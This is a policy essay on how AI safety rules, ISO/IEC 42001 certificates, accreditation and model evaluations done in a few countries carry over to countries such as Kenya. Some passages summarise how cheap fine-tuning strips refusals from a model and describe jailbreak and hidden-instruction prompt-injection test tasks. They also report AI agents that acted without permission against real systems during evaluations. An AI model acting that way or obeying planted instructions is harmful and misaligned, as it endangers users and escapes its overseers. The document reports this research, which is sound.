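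Some large developers have not signed, which could also weaken the effect among those that did. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that when a few companies dominate a market, they can all accept a costly rule without losing customers to one another. The big technology companies, including Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on online hate speech worldwide. But an AI developer that makes its model more cautious everywhere could lose customers in Lagos or Manila to a company that has not signed.

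The code's own effect is also hard to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the final code, so if they run the same safety tests for every market today, they may be continuing what they already did. Enforcement is also recent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not act against companies until 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It would be useful to know whether signatories tightened their practices outside Europe after signing while similar companies that refused to sign did not.

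### Products held back from Europe

Companies can also keep a product out of the strict market, an option that the rule about second versions leaves out. If a company never releases a feature in Europe, it doesn't need a European version that could spread to other markets.

Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, has been delayed on iPhones and iPads in the EU. In June, Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for releasing it on those devices under the Digital Markets Act, and gave no release date (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). Each side blamed the other (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). In October, the Austrian newspaper Heute reported that talks had stalled and EU users were still waiting (*Apple-KI*, 2026).

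The Digital Markets Act is a competition law, so this delay is weak evidence about AI safety rules, but it shows that a company can withhold an AI feature from 27 countries while selling it elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that companies would mostly not apply the Digital Markets Act outside Europe.

*Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google blocked Gemini Spark, which runs errands on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without explaining why. The AI Act does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Privacy law, caution about a new product or a staff shortage could also have contributed.

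Meta has similarly used a licence to divide its market without having to change its models. In September 2024, it released the Llama 3.2 models, and the licence for those that could process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models.

These cases mostly support Christoph. Even large companies that care about the European market can easily treat it differently when they only have to switch something off. None of these cases involves a company selling a more dangerous version of its main model outside Europe, which would be the clearest evidence against Iradukunda. Such a case might be hard to spot, because an outsider would have to run the same tests from several countries and compare the results.

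### Who can read the safety reports

The code requires signatories to send the Commission a report on each model that carries systemic risk, covering its evaluations and safeguards. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. A regulator in Ghana therefore has no right to the full report, even if Ghanaians use the same model.

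The leading developers publish other safety documents, often called system cards or model cards. A card on a public website is among the hardest things in AI to divide by market, since the company would save nothing by blocking readers in Ghana. The same is true of the documents that California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish.

Public reports are useful to foreign regulators only if they are complete and on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Until then, a bank deciding whether to use the model had to rely on Google's general assurances. The reports also focus on the tests the developer thought important, which may not cover the languages its customers speak.

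The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that integrate those models into their own systems enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Outside the EU, such companies usually get whatever documents the developer chooses to offer. A software company in Accra could ask for the same information, and the developer might send it, but Ghanaian law gives the company no comparable right to it.

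### Certificates and supplier contracts

A certificate is one of the easiest pieces of evidence to use across borders, because a company needs only one for a given service and can show it to customers in any country. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States. CEPA calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark".

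AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained the certificate for only parts of their AI operations, so buyers should check what it covers. The first AWS certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A hospital using a different AWS service could not have relied on it. Even for Bedrock, the certificate was not evidence about the individual models.

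It is hard to say how many companies hold such certificates. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset shows who has adopted which standards, so the well-known holders may not be typical of the industry.

Buyers can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt hires a Nairobi company to run its customer-service chatbot and requires it to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Nairobi company writes an AI policy, trains its staff and sets up an incident log. Its staff work for several customers, so they would have to follow two sets of procedures if the company limited these changes to the German contract. If it uses the new procedures for all its customers, the Kenyan ones benefit too, even though they didn't ask for the certificate.

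ISO/IEC 42001 encourages companies to pass requirements on to their suppliers, because one of its controls calls for a process to check that suppliers fit the company's approach to responsible AI. The Nairobi company could send its model developer a questionnaire, but as a small customer it would probably get only a certificate and a link to a public system card.

Roberts and Ziosi describe a "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant buyer changes how its suppliers work by demanding certificates. A retailer can do this to a shirt factory that depends on its orders. Buyers of general-purpose AI have less power because they are spread across many industries. If one hospital group leaves, the developer still has banks, schools and software firms as customers.

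Governments may buy enough to demand more from suppliers. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the example of the "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. An American executive order and later purchasing rules made it a common requirement for suppliers without any treaty. They propose a similar file for AI systems, with comparable measurements of bias and energy use and a record of where the data came from. A buyer in Nairobi would learn more from it than from a management certificate, because it would describe the product itself. So far no government with comparable buying power has made such a file a general condition of sale.

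### How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread

Researchers have studied how trade spread two older management-system standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same type of standard.

Charles Corbett (2006) tested whether the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001, had spread through supply chains. By the end of 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held certificates, and European firms had been the first to seek them in large numbers. Corbett used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to check whether exporters sought certificates because of their foreign customers, whether they then asked their own suppliers to get certified, and whether the standard went on to reach firms that did not export. His results were consistent with the standard spreading in this way.

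Using data on 108 countries over seven years, Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) found that firms adopted ISO 14001 more when it was already common in their country's main export markets. In a 2007 study of 98 countries, they found that a country's adoption also rose with investment from countries where the standard was common, but not with foreign investment in general.

These studies cannot rule out every other explanation, because countries that trade heavily with Germany or Japan may differ from others in ways that also make certificates attractive. But Corbett's survey of firms and Prakash and Potoski's comparisons of countries have different weaknesses, and both suggest that trade helped the standards spread, so it probably did.

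The spread of ISO 9001 is less encouraging for AI than it sounds. The standard reached factories in poorer countries that sold to richer ones, but most countries whose laws don't cite AI safety standards buy AI rather than sell it. Demands from foreign customers could bring these standards to an Indian software exporter or a Kenyan company that labels training data for foreign developers. But those demands give a developer in California no reason to apply the standards in Kenya, unless Kenyan customers become important enough to make their own demands.

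A certificate may also change little inside the company. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 certificates and found that some used the standard in their daily work much more than others. Firms followed it more closely when their customers cared about it, checked up on them and were likely to punish failures. A hospital in a country whose laws don't cite an AI safety standard can ask a supplier for a certificate, but it can rarely check whether the supplier follows the standard or punish it for failures.

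### Used cars

Cars first sold in countries with strict rules can end up in countries where those rules don't apply. The EU, Japan and the United States exported 14 million used cars and other light vehicles between 2015 and 2018, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Used Vehicles and the Environment* (2020). About 80% went to low- and middle-income countries, and Africa was the largest destination. About two-thirds of the 146 countries studied had weak or very weak rules on used vehicles.

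Stricter rules made new cars sold in Europe cleaner and safer, but they did not stop owners from selling old vehicles abroad. Dutch inspectors checked vehicles leaving for Africa and found that most had no valid roadworthiness certificate. Some exporters had also removed valuable parts, such as catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust.

An AI developer might move its European customers to a new model with better safeguards and keep selling the old one cheaply elsewhere. Offering two versions this way would be especially easy, because the developer has already paid to train the old model. A clinic in a poor country might reasonably choose the old model for its price without knowing why it is cheap.

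Importing countries can respond by restricting what they accept. Morocco admits only used vehicles that are less than five years old and meet the Euro 4 emissions standard, so it receives relatively clean ones. Officials can enforce this modest rule by checking a car's papers, and Morocco could write it without designing an emissions test. A government could similarly refuse to buy any AI model that its developer no longer sells in Europe. Applying such a rule to the public would be harder, because people can use a model online without it passing through a border check.

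### Open-weight models and local changes

Companies can apply one standard everywhere only while they control the product, and they lose much of that control when they release a model's weights for anyone to download. A developer that runs its own chatbot can filter answers, look for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this for a copy on someone's own computer in Lagos, where the only safeguards that come with the download are those the developer trained into the model.

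The training of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, in effect extended a Chinese rule to users in countries that never adopted it, much as Iradukunda expects to happen with the European code. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". People abroad who downloaded R1 and ran it on their own computers found that it still avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A month after R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it had trained further to answer such questions.

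Others can remove safety training in the same way. In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then followed many harmful instructions it would previously have refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat. OpenAI had not released that model's weights and could still screen customers' training data. Nobody can screen the data used to train a downloaded model.

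European law has limited influence over these models. The code's transparency chapter does not apply to free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk, as the think tank interface explains. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that providers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and developers abroad face "no meaningful consequences" for ignoring the rules. This argument is too sweeping for companies with sales or offices in Europe, because the Commission can demand information and order recalls. It is closer to the truth for developers with neither, and a recall would do little about copies already downloaded.

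The calculation in the table is also different for a developer that sells nothing in Europe. It has no compliant version to start from, so the safer product would be the extra one, and it would have to pay for all the work of creating it. EU law gives it no reason to do that, though it might if its customers asked or its own government required it.

Local companies often have good reasons to change a model. For example, a firm in Nairobi might download one that gives poor advice in Swahili and train it on 5,000 questions from farmers. The new version would be much better on maize diseases, but it might also be more willing to explain how to poison someone with a pesticide, and the firm would not notice unless it tested for that. The developer's safety report describes only the original model, and no Kenyan rule requires the firm to repeat the tests.

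## When one country accepts another's certificates

A hospital in Nairobi that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a foreign supplier cannot practically inspect the firm that issued it, so it has to trust that someone else has. An international system already checks the firms that issue management-system certificates. Medicines regulators go further and share the full assessment behind an approval.

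### The organisations behind one certificate

Dubai's General Directorate of Identity and Foreigners Affairs, which handles residency in the emirate, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The details in Ali, in *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification*, make it possible to follow the certificate back through four steps:

1. ISO and IEC publish the standard. They do not audit anyone or issue certificates.
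2. BSI, a British certifier, audits the directorate's AI management system and issues the certificate.
3. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) assesses whether BSI is competent and impartial enough to do this, and can suspend its accreditation if the audits are poor.
4. Accreditation bodies from many countries evaluate one another and agree to accept each other's accreditations.

BSI certifies companies, and it is also the United Kingdom's national standards body, so it helps write ISO standards and sells copies of them. Accreditation is supposed to keep these interests from affecting its audits.

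If someone in Dubai thought the directorate did not deserve its certificate, he could complain to BSI and then to the RvA in the Netherlands. BSI did not need accreditation from Dubai's own accreditation body, the Emirates International Accreditation Centre, because certifiers can work in one country under accreditation from another.

Despite the headline, the directorate was probably not the first certified organisation in the country. Dubai Culture (2025), the emirate's arts authority, announced a certificate from the certifier LRQA in March 2025. UKAS, the British accreditation body, later listed LRQA among seven certifiers still completing its pilot programme for this standard. So UKAS accreditation can't have covered the certificate when LRQA issued it, though another body's accreditation may have. A buyer has to check the certificate itself to find out.

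### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation bodies use two documents to assess certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system and covers their competence, impartiality and consistency. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, because auditors need what ISO calls "specialised knowledge" to judge how a company handles AI risks. For example, an auditor whose experience is in factories might not notice that a chatbot company's impact assessment leaves out people who write in Swahili.

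*ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, from ANAB, the main American accreditation body for management systems, lists both documents among its requirements for certifiers seeking accreditation. But accreditation began before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready. Schellman, an American audit firm, had ANAB accreditation by the time it certified Amazon Web Services in November 2024. The earliest certificates therefore relied on the general rules and whatever each accreditation body added to them.

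UKAS ran its pilot partly to work out how to apply the general rules to AI. Its assessors watched certifiers audit real organisations in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. Twelve more certifiers were applying after the first seven. BSI finished first. ITWeb published BSI's announcement in November 2025 as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), and BSI (2026) announced its accreditation by ANAB the following March.

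If accreditation bodies accept each other's work, it is a little odd for one certifier to hold three accreditations. The most likely reason is that customers don't fully trust the arrangement, or haven't heard of it, and prefer an accreditation body they know. An American company may look for ANAB's name on a certificate, and a British one may look for UKAS's.

Firms without accreditation can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. BSI's announcement referred to worries about a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI benefits from that worry because it sells accredited certificates, but a hospital that doesn't know the difference could easily accept a worthless one.

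### The international arrangement since January 2026

Two organisations used to run the agreements between accreditation bodies. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt with laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) dealt with certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026).

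Before an accreditation body can join the new arrangement, assessors from other accreditation bodies check its work against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Six regional groups support these peer evaluations. Two are African, and the others cover Europe, the Americas, the Arab countries, and Asia and the Pacific. Existing accreditations stay valid, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* says the old ILAC and IAF marks are expected to remain in use until at least January 2029.

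Members recognise each other subject by subject. The IAF's system, described in its *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), called a broad category such as management systems a "main scope" and a particular standard such as ISO 9001 a "sub-scope". Members considered each other's results "equally reliable" within a main scope, but "equivalent" only within a sub-scope. Adding a sub-scope required a vote, and IAF (2025) recorded one that added compliance management. It is unclear whether members have approved a sub-scope for ISO/IEC 42001. If they haven't, a buyer can trust that an Indian and a Dutch accreditation body both supervise certifiers properly, but the members have not formally agreed that the resulting AI certificates are equivalent.

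Governments are not parties to the arrangement, so Kenya's health ministry can ignore it. A ministry that wants to use it has to say so in a regulation or contract. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers a model clause requiring certificates to come from certifiers accredited by any member of the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

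With this clause in a tender, a Kenyan hospital could accept certificates from many countries without assessing any certifiers or needing an AI law. It would also exclude the unaccredited sellers. However, like an undated reference to a standard, the clause covers future changes. It includes every accreditation body that joins later, so the ministry would have no say over whose certificates it accepts.

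### Countries that depend on foreign accreditation

The Dutch, British and American accreditation bodies cover ISO/IEC 42001, and others probably do too, but no public count appears to exist. A country needs an accreditation body that has both recognition from its peers for the right subject and assessors who understand AI.

African accreditation bodies have gained recognition in steps. IAF's list of bodies it recognised for product certification includes those of Kenya and Ethiopia and a shared service for southern Africa. Kenya's and South Africa's bodies are also listed for certification of persons, such as welders and inspectors. Neither category would cover an AI management certificate.

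Sharing an accreditation body makes sense for small countries. If only four companies in Malawi want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a national body would have to train AI assessors for one or two certifiers, whose fees would never cover the cost. Using a foreign body is cheaper, though Malawian companies may have to pay for auditors to fly in. The larger drawback may be that nobody in the country learns how to assess AI, so a government that later wants to write its own rules would have few local people to ask.

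### Dubai's own scheme

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone with its own civil and commercial laws, has taken a different approach. Its data protection commissioner has used powers over personal data to create a certification scheme for AI systems. The rule behind the scheme, reproduced in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), covers systems that work with some autonomy and process personal data, which includes most AI that banks use on their customers and staff.

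The strictest part concerns new technology that materially increases the risk to people's security or rights. Nobody may use or offer such a system commercially in the DIFC unless four conditions hold:

- The commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for these systems.
- The system meets them.
- It processes personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved.
- The organisation using or operating it has appointed an "autonomous systems officer" to oversee it.

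The regulation took effect in September 2023, but the commissioner did not publish the certification framework until September 2024. Read literally, the rule banned these systems for a year, because nobody could meet the first condition. In practice, full enforcement began only in January 2026, according to *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), an article for the compliance software company Vanta.

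Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024) describes a framework in which one part sets out how a firm applies to the commissioner for accreditation as a certification body, and the other sets out how that firm certifies a system. The commissioner therefore accredits certification bodies, as the RvA accredits BSI, and needs no approval from other accreditation bodies. Outside experts still had some influence. Global Privacy Assembly's *Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) reports that an advisory committee with members from foreign data protection authorities and privacy organisations worked on the scheme.

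Suppose a bank in the DIFC wants to use a new AI tool that ranks job applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the bank or its supplier has a process for managing AI, but the DIFC scheme requires a certifier to assess the tool itself. A rejected applicant can also ask the bank for evidence that the tool meets the certification requirements, which is a clearer right to evidence than people get from an ISO certificate. The bank may leave out trade secrets, but it must give the commissioner the full version on request.

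The DIFC scheme has had few certifiers. In November 2025 White Label Consultancy was the only outside firm approved to certify systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025). By September 2026 there was at least one more, Middle East Privacy, which Malik's article promotes both as a certifier and as a supplier of outsourced autonomous systems officers. A firm that did both jobs for one client would be certifying a system its own employee oversees. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from offering management-system consultancy for this reason, and the commissioner would need to enforce a similar separation.

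The scheme also covers only one kind of risk. A model could help someone make a weapon without using personal data, so data protection powers are a poor basis for testing that capability. And if the hiring tool runs on an American model, the certifier may have little more access to the model than the bank does.

The DIFC has proposed a Regulation 11 that would let its commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks. The consultation closed in July 2026. Hadef & Partners expects the change to spare some companies a second certification (*AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*). The DIFC should not simply treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as equivalent to its own, though, because a certificate for an organisation gives too little evidence about any one of its tools. The DIFC knows the standard, having received its own certificate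 under it in November 2026, as GDN Online's *DIFC first to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* reports.

Few places could copy the whole scheme. The DIFC can exclude a system from a valuable financial market, and many firms there can afford a certifier. But many countries already have a data protection authority, and some of those authorities may have similar powers they have never used for AI.

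### Three legal ways to accept a foreign result

Trade law encourages governments to accept foreign test results where they can, but mostly lets them decide how. Suppose Australia's regulator has approved an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, and Kenya is deciding what to do with that approval.

| Legal basis | What Kenya does | Who decides whether the tool may be sold in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition agreement | Signs a treaty under which each country accepts results from the other's approved assessors | Kenya's rules apply, but an Australian assessor can judge whether the tool meets them |
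| Unilateral acceptance | Writes into its own law that an Australian approval is enough | In effect, the Australian regulator |
| Reliance | Reads the Australian assessment and gives it weight | The Kenyan regulator |

Governments often use mutual recognition agreements to save exporters a second round of tests, even when the two countries have different rules. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, assessors in a country that has an agreement with the EU can be authorised to check high-risk AI systems for the European market. To get such an agreement, a country needs competent assessors and usually something to offer in return. A country with no AI rules can't offer equivalent recognition, because it has no requirements for European assessors to test against.

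Unilateral acceptance is quicker to set up and easier to end. Switzerland and the EU used to recognise each other's assessments of medical devices. New EU rules took effect in May 2021, and because of a wider political dispute, the EU did not extend the agreement to cover them. Switzerland kept accepting European certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. The EU did not reciprocate, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives there. Indonesia's promise to accept American approval of medical devices is also one-sided, but it is part of a trade agreement, so Indonesia can't withdraw it simply by changing its own law.

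Reliance leaves the importing country with more control. The World Health Organization (WHO) stresses that a regulator relying on another's work remains responsible for its own decision. The Kenyan regulator could accept the Australian findings on the X-ray tool's software and then ask how well the tool detects tuberculosis in patients who also have HIV, who are much more common in Kenya than in Australia. The regulator would still need some experts, but fewer than for a full review.

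### How reliance works for medicines

A small medicines regulator may have a handful of people to review applications for drugs that a larger agency has already spent months assessing. The WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2012, lets the smaller regulator use that earlier work. The original procedure covers products that the WHO has "prequalified", meaning it has assessed their quality, safety and effectiveness, mainly for international buyers.

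1. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator, declares that the product is the same one the WHO assessed, and agrees to let the WHO share its reports.
2. The WHO gives the regulator its full assessment and inspection reports, which the regulator must keep confidential.
3. The regulator checks that the product matches and considers local questions, such as whether the drug will survive storage in a hot climate. It aims to decide within 90 days and may refuse.
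4. After approval, the manufacturer reports changes to the product, and the WHO tells participating regulators if it suspends or withdraws its own approval.

The reports are much more useful than a certificate because they include the weaknesses reviewers found and how the company answered them. The regulator can see why the WHO approved the drug and judge whether those reasons hold in its own country. A later version of the procedure uses reports from established regulators, such as the European Medicines Agency, in the same way.

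Without such arrangements, delays can be long. Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues (2016) found that it commonly took four to seven years from a product's first regulatory submission, usually in a rich country, to its final approval in sub-Saharan Africa. Much of the delay arose because companies and regulators took each step only after the last one had finished. Reliance shortens the national review, but it doesn't remove the earlier delay if a company waits three years before applying.

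The fastest well-known case is an Ebola vaccine that the WHO prequalified in November 2019. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Burundi, Ghana and Zambia had all licensed it by mid-February 2020, about 90 days later. Ordinary drugs will usually take longer, because in this case an outbreak was under way and African regulators had prepared together.

Joint reviews, in which several countries share the work, have also helped. East Africa's medicines harmonisation programme reported that registration times fell from about 24 months to 8 to 14 months. Such figures probably overstate its effect somewhat, because companies tend to choose joint review for products they expect to pass.

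Richer countries use reliance too. Singapore's regulator aims to complete a full review of a new drug within 270 working days. That target can fall to 60 if at least two of its chosen foreign agencies have approved the drug and the company supplies a full assessment report. The report makes the shorter review possible, because a regulator that knew only the result would have to repeat much of the work or accept the result on trust.

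### What AI lacks for the same arrangement

Some AI products could already go through a similar process. An AI tool that reads X-rays is a medical device, so a Kenyan regulator can ask for the evidence behind its approval in the United States or Australia. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a bank's chatbot.

Most countries make no approval decision that another country's regulator could rely on. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release. China comes closest, because companies have to register public generative AI services with the internet regulator after a security assessment. Government institutes elsewhere test models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results. A small regulator could still learn from an institute's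 findings, but it would have to judge for itself whether they were serious enough to keep a model out of hospitals, which is where it most needs help.

Even when a full report exists, such as those the European Commission receives under the Code of Practice, a small regulator normally can't get it. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. Kenya could ask for one, but it would first have to choose an authority that can keep the reports secure and has staff who can understand them.

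The developer could also agree to share its report, as drug manufacturers do. But a manufacturer agrees because it can't legally sell its drug in Kenya until the regulator registers it. A developer can offer its chatbot there without approval, so it gains little by sharing a confidential report. For some uses, Kenya could give developers a reason to share, for instance by letting public hospitals buy only from those that do.

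Finally, the regulator needs proof that people are using the version that was assessed. A drug has a fixed formula, a named factory and a batch number on the box, and an inspector can send a sample to a laboratory. A hospital can do an equivalent check on a model it downloads. The assessor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files, and the hospital can recalculate it from its own copy. If anyone has changed even one number in the files, the codes will almost certainly differ. The hash would not cover the instructions and filters that the hospital's supplier adds around the model, so the supplier would have to record those separately.

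Most people use models that run on the developer's computers, where a customer can't calculate a hash. The developer can change the model, its instructions or its filters overnight and keep the same product name. A regulator could require the developer to give each version a permanent number and announce changes in advance, much as drug manufacturers report changes to a product. It could also ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions every week and investigate any shift in the answers. Neither method is as good as a laboratory sample, because a developer could mislabel a version and weekly questions would miss a change that affected only other subjects.

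## What model evaluations done in a few countries show for the rest

Suppose a British institute tests a new model, and a regulator in Nairobi confirms that Kenyan hospitals use the same version. She can learn a lot from the results, even though she did not choose the questions, pay for the work or watch the tests. But some results describe the model itself, while others describe how it behaved in English, under British law and with whatever filters the developer had switched on.

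### Findings about the model and findings about its use

A model's weights are the same in Nairobi and London. If the institute shows that the model can break into a company's network, someone in Kenya with the same version can probably get it to do the same. Kenya learns this without paying for the test and would gain little by repeating it.

A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is less reliable than a finding that it can, because testers who fail have shown only that they could not get the model to do it with the time and tools they had. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in a 2025 exercise on hacking, two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The scores may therefore have understated what the models could do.

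Some warnings from model evaluations are useful almost anywhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A Kenyan bank that wants an agent to handle payments can conclude from this, without a local study, that it should limit what the agent can access.

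Other findings depend on local law. A test of whether models help people break copyright included a question about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was no longer a violation there. In the United Kingdom, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, the same answer could be a violation until the end of 2035.

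The table applies this to findings that a Kenyan regulator might read in a British report.

| Finding in the British report | Does it hold for the same version in Kenya? |
|---|---|
| The model can carry out a cyberattack | Probably |
| Testers could not get the model to carry out a cyberattack | Only if they tried hard enough, with good tools |
| The model refuses dangerous requests in English | Yes for English, but other languages need their own test |
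| A filter blocks most dangerous answers | Only if the Kenyan service uses the same filter |
| The model's answers comply with copyright law | Only where Kenyan law is the same |

### The joint testing exercises

The best public evidence on how far evaluation results carry over from one country to others comes from three joint testing exercises published by members of the international network of AI safety institutes. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. The network, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

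| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Subjects | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, copyright, jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, with the UK for hacking | Singapore, with the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

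In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems. Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, while the United Kingdom measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to how long an answer could be and how the software picked out the final number (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. A government that saw only Singapore's first result would have thought the model made nearly three times as many mistakes as it did.

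In the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, Singapore ran them through both models, and speakers of each language marked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones.

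Results varied widely around that average. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

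The exercise also compared human markers with a much cheaper AI marker. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the AI marker accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give the harmful information.

The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system. Each of the two models received 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models.

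An agent could fail a task by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. These pass rates therefore do not mean that the agents behaved dangerously more than half the time. The samples were also small enough, at 156 tasks, that chance could easily move a result near 46% by eight points in either direction.

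AI markers were less reliable at assessing agents than at assessing chatbots. Two of them disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A country that relied on automatic marking in those languages could badly misjudge a model.

Even the official accounts of the exercise disagree. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that "Model E" got worse at hacking when testers increased the randomness of its answers, while "Model F" hardly changed. The UK AISI summary reverses the two models. The full report is probably right, since it includes the detailed results, but an official who had read only the summary would not know that the accounts conflict.

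Some members had much more control in these exercises than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, marked Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They found none for Canada either, so money does not fully explain the pattern, and either country may have chosen its role. Kenya's tasks did add fraud risks that concern Kenyans to an international test, but it is unclear whether Kenya could repeat that test by itself.

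### Safety differences between languages

Later studies have found much larger gaps than the second exercise did. *LSR* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for harmful requests was about 90% in English but between 35 and 55% in four West African languages.

When a model fails to refuse a question about poison, its answer may still be harmless because it is nonsense. Vij and colleagues found more meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in other languages. As models become more fluent in these languages, the same failures to refuse could become more dangerous.

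The size of the gap also depends on which marker scores the answers. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares ten African languages with English translations of the same prompts. One automatic marker counted few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. The researchers' own marker counted more refusals, perhaps partly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), on refusals in Somali, reduces this problem by having a native speaker check a sample of the automatic marks.

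Models could also refuse legitimate questions in some languages out of excess caution. *HealMed* (2026) tested this with medical questions in nine languages, collecting 3,600 answers from each of four models. Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili (about six of 400) and 2% in Zulu (about eight of 400). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

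Ability also varies by language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages. A task was counted as solved if an agent completed it at least once in three attempts. By that measure, scores were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in the other languages than in English. Larger models did not close the gap. Most of the translation was automatic, so mistranslated tasks may account for some of the gap.

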